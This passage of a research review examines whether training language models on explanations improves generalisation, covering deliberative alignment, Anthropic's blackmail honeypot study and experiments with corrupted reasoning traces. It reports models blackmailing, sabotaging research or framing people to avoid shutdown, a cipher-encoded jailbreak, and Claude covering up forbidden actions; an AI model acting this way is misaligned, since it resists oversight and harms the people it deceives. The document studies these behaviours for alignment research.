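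The benefit would plausibly shrink as data grow, because an explanation can tell a model something that it couldn't learn from a thousand labels but could learn from a hundred thousand. That doesn't explain the actual harm, though, and Ross and colleagues did not establish its cause. They did find that the harm wasn't simply a side effect of lower accuracy, since changes on the ordinary test imperfectly predicted changes on the robustness tests, with correlations as low as 0.50 in size. Results on HANS and CAD were only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.27, so "robustness" here covers several different things, and a model can improve on one without improving on the others.

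The content of the explanations also mattered. On CommonsenseQA with 1,000 examples, explanations of why the right option is right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and a flowing paragraph that covered both lowered it by 1.7. ECQA's annotators had to write all three.

These models are tiny by current standards. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more from rationales or lost less, which is encouraging for models a thousand times the size. But the trend is based on two sizes per family, and it disappeared when Ross and colleagues compared models across families. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models with billions of parameters.

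*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of a misleading pattern appearing in 10 per cent and 90 per cent of fine-tuning data, on maths, instruction-following and questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate. So newer models can still pick up shortcuts in fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't involve rationales.

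Rationales can even encourage shortcuts. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025), some of the rationales that large models write for small ones don't support the answer or add nothing to the question. If a rationale doesn't lead to the answer, the small model can answer correctly only by finding a direct link between question and answer, which may be spurious. The paper proposes training the small model to answer from correct rationales and revise incorrect ones, weighting training examples according to the model's loss on them. This improved results on both familiar and out-of-distribution reasoning tests.

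### Training on reasoning about rules

Companies that train chat models face the same problem with behaviour. They want a model to refuse dangerous requests and act honestly in situations that training didn't cover. A model that has seen thousands of good responses may have learned the principle behind them, or only to refuse requests that contain certain words.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early method of training on reasons for this purpose. Earlier methods used written safety rules to choose good responses but trained the model only on those responses, so it had to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead trained its o-series reasoning models on chains of thought that refer to the rules. It starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant rules into the model's instructions, collects the model's reasoning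 and answer, and deletes the rules from the instructions. Fine-tuning on the result teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that can see the rules. People write the rules but not the chains of thought or answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods with a letter-substitution cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the attempt to trick it, finds the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses. A model that had only learned to react to suspicious words would have found none in the encoded request.

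OpenAI reports strong generalisation to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. However, its main comparison is between o1 and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which differ from o1 in many ways, including that they didn't reason at length before answering. The comparison therefore shows that OpenAI's approach as a whole worked well, but not how much of the improvement came from training on reasons.

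In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by other reasoning models. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had learned from reasoning written by models of their own kind. The smaller models learned their teachers' way of reasoning but still complied with some harmful requests, typically after writing a passage of reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each request, many requests that had succeeded on a single try received a safe response more than half the time.

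To find where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its own earlier self. They averaged the difference between the two models' predictions over all $L$ tokens of a prompt and response:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\bigr)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the fine-tuned and original models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as they disagree. Unsafe responses had a lower average divergence than safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the original model. The measurement is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning taught the students to write refusals with safety reasoning, which the original models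 would rarely write. Safe responses would therefore show a larger divergence regardless of where the unsafe ones came from.

A related measure compares the two models' internal states at the last token. Picking whichever of the eight responses least resembled the original model on this measure cut successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by about 8 per cent on GSM8K and about 11 per cent on a test of general knowledge. The safety gain remained when the students had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

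### Claude and the ethics of blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, provides a more controlled comparison. It followed up a failure that Anthropic had published the year before, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Such scenarios are called honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues averaged results over three kinds, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

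The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on situations very like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots and responded to them, and another model filtered out every response that gave in to the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent, even though every transcript showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the test.

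Next the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, telling it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed the instructions before training, much as OpenAI had removed its rules, and again kept only well-behaved responses. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on those written with the best version of the instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. A larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

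Low scores on tests so similar to the training data are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations, so Kutasov and colleagues built a second dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, and the AI itself faces no temptation. In one example, a security architect for a power grid is losing to fast automated attacks. Staff must approve any automatic defence that might affect more than a tenth of the network, and the architect asks how far to raise that limit. Claude declines to name a number and explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests letting software act alone only where the action is easy to reverse.

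Just 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot training.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypots, well-behaved responses | 15% |
| Honeypots, well-behaved responses with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
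| Advice, without the step that improves the users' questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

The last row concerns how Claude wrote the advice. Claude drafted a response under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It then reviewed the exchange against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Skipping that rewrite left misbehaviour at 19 per cent, not far below where it started. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions made no clear difference.

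On a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, the advice set also did better than honeypot training. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. Training on near-copies of the test had reduced misbehaviour on it without fixing much else, just as a model can pass the ordinary SNLI test by counting words.

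### Documents and stories

The advice dataset trained models on examples. Kutasov and colleagues also tried taking a base model, which had trained only on general text, and continuing its training on documents Claude had written about good behaviour. Some were imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AIs behaving well, with narration of how the character felt and why it acted as it did. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chats.

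Training on a large and carefully built collection reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the 22 and 3 per cent above, since they cover only blackmail and the starting model had much less safety training. None of the stories was designed around blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

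Kutasov and colleagues tried stories because of a theory about why the model failed. Safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of a model using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model was given a honeypot, it treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the theory. If the theory is right, the documents may have worked by changing what the model expects an AI to be like rather than by convincing it with arguments. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

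### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model good behaviour is not enough and that it must also learn why the behaviour makes sense. Their main evidence is the drop from 15 to 3 per cent. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because they got similar results in a smaller comparison where every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. But the two sets of responses differed in more than the reasons they included.

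The instructions behind the better responses told Claude to follow rules, speak up against unjust ones and leave final decisions to people. The sample response written under them follows these instructions by planning to document the situation, object to an unfair metric and use proper channels. A model that copied those actions without the accompanying reasons might also blackmail less. The other set of responses included reasons too. In its sample response, the model is competing with a rival AI system and refuses to sabotage it, saying that safety is an ethical imperative and that sabotage could create unpredictable risks. So the comparison is between responses with a little ethical reasoning and responses with a lot, and the two sets also differ somewhat in conduct.

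In the failed version of the advice dataset, too, having an explanation in the training data was evidently not enough. Claude had written those responses under instructions to follow the constitution, and advice on a dilemma nearly always comes with some explanation, yet training on them without the rewrite achieved almost nothing. The rewrite could have supplied better reasons, better advice or a more consistent character, and a single misbehaviour rate doesn't show which of these mattered.

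The presence of reasons also doesn't explain why training on advice carried over further than training on honeypots. The 85-million-token honeypot set appears to be the one with the ethical reasoning, and it reduced misbehaviour in honeypots as much as the advice did, but it did worse on the broader assessment. The advice differed in being less like the test, and it probably carried over further because the model couldn't succeed by learning what to do in one kind of plot.

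*Teaching Claude Why* also reports cases where behaviour improved without added reasons. In one experiment, the researchers left the harmful requests in reinforcement-learning exercises unchanged, but added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that were of no use for the task. Behaviour in the honeypots then improved faster. They also mention that misbehaviour falls further when a "ruthless" instruction, telling the model to stop at nothing, is put before well-behaved responses during training, even though the reasons in those responses stay the same.

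"Reasoning" in these datasets means the explanation a user can read. The researchers had switched off the hidden reasoning that Claude can do before it responds. But the trained model also writes more before it acts. A model trained on the advice set, when faced with Kyle's plan to wipe it, goes through five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and decides to comply. As with reason-first training, the improvement could come from changed parameters, from the extra text at test time, or from both. The misbehaviour rate doesn't show whether that text is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what actually determined the model's choice.

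A cleaner experiment would remove the reasons from the final advice responses, keep the recommendations, and train a second model on the result. If misbehaviour still fell to about 1 per cent, the reasons would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 20 per cent, the case for them would be strong. So far, the evidence supports the broader claim that well-written responses containing good reasons can improve behaviour far from the training data. The reasons probably contribute, since the extra instructions were aimed at careful thinking and the responses changed accordingly, but nobody has measured how much.

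Claude wrote the dilemmas, responses, rewrites and documents, working from Anthropic's constitution, so none of the explanations tested here were written by people. Ross and colleagues tested human-written rationales, but on far smaller models and much simpler tasks, so we can't tell from the two sets of results whether people or models write better explanations for this purpose.

### How long the effect lasts

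Fine-tuning is rarely the last stage of training, and a change in behaviour is of little use if the next stage erases it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with only generic fine-tuning and three that had first been trained on the constitution documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The three trained on the documents kept their advantage, and their behaviour continued to improve.

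This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning exercises were aimed at harmlessness and so pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. It didn't show what would happen after long training on something unrelated, such as coding, or on tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when tasks reward it. They report that Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and that Opus 4.5 scored zero on the honeypots.

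A small independent experiment was less reassuring. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They trained one version on about 3,000 model-written documents and another on question-and-answer pairs with similar content, then scored both on 26 questions about animal welfare. The version trained on documents scored 77 per cent and the other scored 40 per cent. The first also showed more compassion for humans, whom the documents hadn't covered. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

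The comparison unfairly favoured the documents, since that model trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the other on only 0.19 million. The documents also weren't explanations in the usual sense, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately left out moral arguments and portrayed concern for animals as something that competent institutions practise and that leads to good results. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about the Claude result, because it shows that a modest amount of ordinary training can remove an effect that carried over to unfamiliar cases when first tested. Anthropic's effect may have lasted because its document collection was roughly sixty times as large, at more than 300 million tokens, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

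Anthropic's researchers still treated the problem as unsolved at the end of 2026. Writing for the team that studies Claude's inner workings, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team was judging many kinds of training and did not compare data with reasons to data without them, so its view doesn't contradict the results from seven months earlier. *Teaching Claude Why* had also found that training on honeypots did little to fix behaviour outside honeypots. But by the time Lindsey wrote, Anthropic had been using the newer methods for several generations of models, and Lindsey still lists attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the recent behaviour of Claude and other AI systems.

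## What happens when the explanations are scrambled, shortened or wrong

The blackmail experiments didn't show whether the models benefited from the reasons in their training data or from something that came with them, such as better conduct. A more direct test is to damage one property of the rationales, train a fresh copy of the model on the damaged version, and measure how much of the gain remains. If shuffling the words of every rationale doesn't reduce the gain, then the gain didn't depend on word order.

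Researchers disagree about what language models get from rationales. The main hypotheses are correct logic, useful words, room for more computation, and a format to follow. Under each hypothesis, different kinds of damage to the rationales should affect the model's performance.

| What a rationale might supply | Damage that should remove the gain | Damage that should do little harm |
|---|---|---|
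| Correct logic: valid steps from the question to the answer | Wrong or irrelevant steps | Rewording |
| Useful words: the ideas that connect the question to the answer | Removing the key words | Shuffling them |
| Room for computation: more passes through the network before the answer | Moving the rationale after the answer | Replacing it with filler of the same length |
| A format: habits such as breaking a problem into steps and checking them | Breaking up the sequence of steps | Wrong facts or numbers inside a step |

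A rationale could supply several of these at once, and the mix could vary from task to task.

### Scrambled words

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on CommonsenseQA and two other multiple-choice datasets, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (how one physical quantity affects another). A larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale, averaging 36 tokens. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-2, one of the small models.

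| Rationale in the training data | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Before the answer | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Before the answer, words shuffled | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| After the answer | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| After the answer, words shuffled | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| After the answer, 15 key words only | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| After the answer, the same 15 words shuffled | 71.2 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
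| After the answer, 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

Rationales helped whether they came before or after the answer, but they helped more after it. The other two student models, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, showed the same pattern on all three datasets. A model trained to explain after answering can't use the rationale to work out its answer, so the gain must have come from what training changed in its parameters. Shi and colleagues later found that training models to explain after answering lowered accuracy. Their rationales were several times as long and would have made up much more of the training loss, which may explain the disagreement.

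Shuffling the words of rationales that came after the answer lowered GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA by about one point, which could be chance. Shuffling rationales that came before the answer lowered it to 34.6, little more than half of what GPT-2 scored with no rationales. That drop probably overstates how much the model had relied on coherent reasoning. On QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would score about 50, the same shuffling left the three student models with scores between 21 and 45, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer.

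Wadhwa and colleagues also replaced a random share of each rationale with blank markers. Replacing up to 20 per cent did little harm, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. When the rationale came first, accuracy fell quickly once 40 per cent was replaced, and at 60 per cent it was worse than with label-only training. Many of these models wrote blank markers until they ran out of space. When the rationale came after the answer, the model kept some of its gain with up to 60 per cent replaced, and beyond that it did about as well as with labels alone.

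Another test put a fixed number of copies of one meaningless token before the answer. GPT-2 improved as the number rose to about 11, then levelled off and eventually got worse. It never matched the copy trained on real rationales. Extra computation before the answer could therefore explain part of the gain from rationales placed there, but it can't explain a gain from text placed after the answer.

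To find the 15 key words in each rationale, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input affects the output. It starts from a blank input $x'$, moves towards the real input $x$ in $p$ small steps, and averages how sensitive the output $f$ is to word $i$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{p}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

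For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the words kept from the explanation include "strength", "throw" and "faster". Training on such lists, with the words in any order, worked as well as training on full sentences. Words that merely tend to appear in similar contexts to the answer gave almost no gain, so the list has to link the answer to the question.

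People were worse than integrated gradients at choosing the words. On QuaRel, lists that crowd workers picked from the same rationales raised GPT-2's accuracy to 67.1%, compared with 71.3% for the automatic lists. Measured against the automatic lists, the workers' lists had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.59, which implies that they were about a fifth shorter. That may partly explain the lower accuracy.

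These results fit the useful-words account. Learning to predict "strength" and "throw" after a question about pitching strengthens the associations that also favour "bodybuilder". But commonsense questions like this one need only one or two associations. Shuffled words are much less likely to teach a model to solve a problem that needs eight steps.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace even has to be about the right problem. They needed traces that a program could check, so they trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that scores each cell $n$ as

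$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n), \qquad h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not explored, and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest score until it gets to the goal. The trace logs each cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* explores it. A checking program replays a model's trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall, explores a cell that isn't on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

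The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on mazes alone. Each training set had 500,000 problems. In the swapped version, every maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of an unrelated maze. A path counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

The tests used five kinds of maze. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, drunkard mazes resemble caves, and random-wall mazes have 30 to 50 per cent of their cells blocked. The table gives accuracy to the nearest per cent, with the percentage of correct answers that had a valid trace in brackets. The last three rows come from an additional test on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model that the researchers fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English.

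| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on Wilson, answers only | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From scratch on Wilson, correct traces | 80 (98) | 83 (97) | 54 (92) | 0 | 0 |
| From scratch on Wilson, swapped traces | 83 (0) | 85 (0) | 53 (0) | 12 (0) | 0 |
| From scratch on random walls, correct traces | 41 (89) | 45 (93) | 20 (85) | 62 (85) | 56 (81) |
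| From scratch on random walls, swapped traces | 46 (0) | 51 (0) | 29 (0) | 95 (0) | 89 (0) |
| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 100 | 99 | 78 | 62 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 99 (100) | 53 (34) | 6 (7) |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98 (0) | 98 (0) | 77 (0) | 38 (0) | 1 (0) |

For models trained from scratch on Wilson mazes, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones on familiar mazes and better on drunkard mazes. For models trained on random walls, swapped traces worked far better than correct ones, and a second random starting point and a second random swap gave the same result. Neither model trained on swapped traces ever wrote a valid trace, so correct logic can't explain these gains.

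The swapped models may have done better partly because their traces were easier to write. A model trained on correct traces has to produce a long series of exact steps about the maze it is given, while a swapped model only has to produce something that looks like an A* search. The model trained on correct random-wall traces produced malformed text in 31 per cent of its outputs, compared with 4 per cent for its swapped counterpart.

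A swapped trace is also a real search on a grid of the same size, so a model could still learn from it which cells are neighbours and how distances work. Its length also gives the model a lot of room for computation before the answer. Training on filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, but Valmeekam and colleagues didn't try it.

They also swapped only some of the traces in training sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy dipped when they swapped some traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces, weakened the link between correct answers and valid traces even more. The model trained on correct random-wall traces went from 56 to 89 per cent accuracy on its own kind of maze, while the share of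 its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

The results for Qwen3-8B are very different, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent with the rest because swapped traces raised the model's score on Wilson mazes far above its untuned level of about 1 per cent. Training on answers alone did better than swapped traces on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct traces gave the best results on four of the five, leading by 21 points on depth-first mazes, and on all three loop-free kinds every correct answer had a valid trace. The researchers point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before. Even so, once a model could learn the task from answers, only relevant traces improved its results further.

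Swapping has limits in small models too. On Puduppully and colleagues' grade-school maths problems, models trained on swapped traces got 82 per cent right at familiar lengths, but on longer problems they did little better than always answering zero.

### Wrong facts with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on pretrained models answering questions about a text. Each trace gave the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. The correct trace labels this a "during" question and cites the sentence about his job at a museum in the same years. The incorrect trace gives the wrong type and an irrelevant sentence, but the answer after it is still right.

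The three datasets were CoTemp, on events that overlap in time; MARCO, on real search queries; and bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
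| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces clearly beat answers alone in only one of the seven comparisons. They beat incorrect traces in four and lost in three, so the table doesn't show that incorrect traces are just as good. On CoTemp, incorrect traces did better than correct ones for both small models but worse for the 8B model.

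There is also reason to doubt the test itself. On MARCO, models trained on incorrect traces cited the right passage in their own traces more often than models trained on correct ones (53 per cent versus 41 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B). That is hard to explain if the incorrect training traces always cited the wrong passage. Either the scoring was lenient or the incorrect traces still held useful information.

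Bhambri and colleagues then compared how useful a trace is for training with how well people understand it. They fine-tuned models on CoTemp using four kinds of trace: long ones from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those, explanations of those, and the short correct traces described above. Four groups of 25 people each rated one kind on a five-point scale. The long traces gave the highest accuracy in every model but one, but readers found them the hardest to follow, rating their interpretability 3.39 on average. The short correct traces rated above 4.5 on every measure of interpretability but gave the lowest accuracy. The traces also differ in more than readability, because R1 is a much stronger model and its traces contain far more working than a two-part template.

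### Structure and content in long traces

In the mazes and the question-answering sets, the damaged traces kept their form. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) damaged the form and content of traces separately, using a larger model and harder problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Its average score on four sets of competition mathematics was 56.7 per cent before training and 66.3 per cent after training on intact traces. The table shows the results for damaged traces.

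| Damage | A third to a half of the items | About two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 62.0 | 2.7 |
| Sentences with phrases such as "wait" removed | 65.9 | not tested | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Both they and Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that training on traces that end in wrong answers keeps most of the gain. Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because two of the four test sets have only 30 and 40 problems, but the larger losses are convincing. Shuffling every step took the model back to its starting level, and over 92 per cent of its responses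 then opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

The experiment with random digits shows that training can average out random errors in the arithmetic, but not that the arithmetic is unimportant. If 70 per cent of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and each wrong digit only 7 per cent. A model that learns these frequencies and favours the most likely digit will usually write the right one. When every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other, and accuracy falls to 2.7 per cent.

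Deleting or replacing a step also changes the content of a trace, not just its structure. Replacing all the steps resembles the maze swap, but here the result was 12 points worse than with no training. One likely reason is that these traces mixed steps from many problems, while each swapped maze trace stayed intact. Another is that Qwen2.5-32B could already solve more than half of the problems, so its score had room to fall.

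Yu and colleagues argue that long traces mainly teach habits, such as breaking a problem down and sustaining a long derivation, that help a model use what it already knows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 444 problems that it had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and it improved on other problems. They also found that training on 500 problems with up to 128 traces each gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 16,000 problems with up to four each. Both results support the format account for models that already have the relevant knowledge.

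### Shortened rationales

Long traces take more compute to train on, so developers have a practical reason to shorten them. The effect depends on what they cut. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a stronger one, whose reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters per block. The student succeeded on 41.5 per cent of tasks when trained with full reasoning and 33.6 per cent when trained with none. Cutting each block off at 500 characters gave 31.0 per cent, and at 250 characters 26.8 per cent. Truncated reasoning was probably worse than none because the student learned to stop its own reasoning partway through.

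Removing whole steps from an explanation does less harm than removing single words. *EPiC* (2025) found that a method for pruning individual tokens gave worse results than deleting steps at random. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced much of the damage from pruning tokens to lost symbols in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*. They compared methods set to remove 30 per cent of the text. Two methods kept the tokens that were hardest for a model to predict, and these deleted 30 per cent of the numbers and mathematical symbols. A third, trained to judge which tokens were important, deleted only 15 per cent of them and removed more of the common words, such as "the". The third method gave much better results on maths, but its advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped the other two from deleting symbols.

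Lyu and colleagues also had a model rewrite traces at four levels, from trimming spare words to discarding the original plan and starting again from a template. Maths accuracy fell steadily as the rewriting became more drastic, but on general-knowledge tests drastic rewriting did at least as well as light trimming. This fits the commonsense results of Wadhwa and colleagues, where a few words in any order were enough. Maths problems require exact quantities in a workable order, while general questions can often be answered by many routes.

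### Room for computation

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so writing more tokens before answering gives it more computation. If rationales helped only for this reason, an equal number of dots would help as much. Most tests of this idea change the text a trained model reads or writes without retraining it, so they show only how the text affects the model at test time.

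*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that putting filler (dots or a count) between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of large open-weight models on four kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7 per cent of systems of equations when it answered directly, 39.2 per cent when it wrote 25 dots first, and 45.8 per cent when it counted to 25 first. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model hadn't yet seen the question.

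Extra length adds much less once a model is reasoning in words. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many answers to the same question from 25 models and paired short and long answers that followed the same plan. On competition maths, the longer answers from 13 separately trained reasoning models were half a point less accurate on average. Longer answers helped in a few other models, where the successful ones tended to use the extra text to check the work rather than just restate it. In a second experiment, Wang and Reid hid all the numbers in a trace and asked models to finish the problem. Wordier traces helped, but the same amount of filler didn't. So extra tokens seem to help a model that would otherwise have to answer at once, but they don't replace useful intermediate results.

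The length of a trace is also a poor measure of how much work a problem needs. In the maze experiments, the model trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for harder Wilson mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal. It solved only five, and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

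### Whether to call it reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should call these tokens "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces" instead of "reasoning" or "thinking". They object that the usual words suggest a readable record of how the model got its answer, when little evidence supports this. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and that some passages may make sense to a reader, but they deny that this helps the reader reliably judge whether the answer is right.

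In an experiment by members of Kambhampati's group, people who saw a model's trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept its answer, including when the answer was wrong. Making traces readable may also reduce accuracy. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek's model did worse after the company retrained it to stop mixing English and Chinese. They therefore recommend checking the answer itself, with a separate program where possible, and letting the trace take whatever form works best.

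As a tentative alternative, they suggest treating the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task $T$, a useful addition $A$ is any text that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P\bigl(\text{LLM}(T + A)\ \text{solves}\ T\bigr) > P\bigl(\text{LLM}(T)\ \text{solves}\ T\bigr)$$

This condition doesn't require $A$ to make sense to a person, though a correct derivation may be one of the most effective additions. The formula describes what a useful trace achieves, but not why some texts achieve it and others don't.

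The maze and question-answering experiments come from the same group at Arizona State University, and their results may not generalise far. The most striking results come from small models trained only on mazes, and the advantage of swapped traces disappeared in a pretrained model with eight billion parameters. Mazes are also unusual because the whole problem is visible and any legal path counts. The damaged traces also kept a consistent form. The models in Li and colleagues' study lost the whole gain when the steps no longer followed from one another, although Kambhampati and colleagues cite that study as further evidence that models tolerate meaningless traces.

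A model trained on relevant text may still use it, even though a model can also learn to answer well after irrelevant text. Qwen3-8B solved 99 per cent of depth-first mazes with correct traces and 77 per cent with swapped ones, which suggests that it was using their contents. Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that anyone who reads a trace as a record of the model's reasoning has to prove that it is one, and that a difference in accuracy isn't enough proof.

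*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two by separating the tokens from their meaning in English. The tokens can store intermediate results that the model needs for its next step, whether or not the English sentences describe what the model is doing. For example, a model might write "21" in a sentence about adding two numbers and then use the 21, even if it got that number some other way.

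## Whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer

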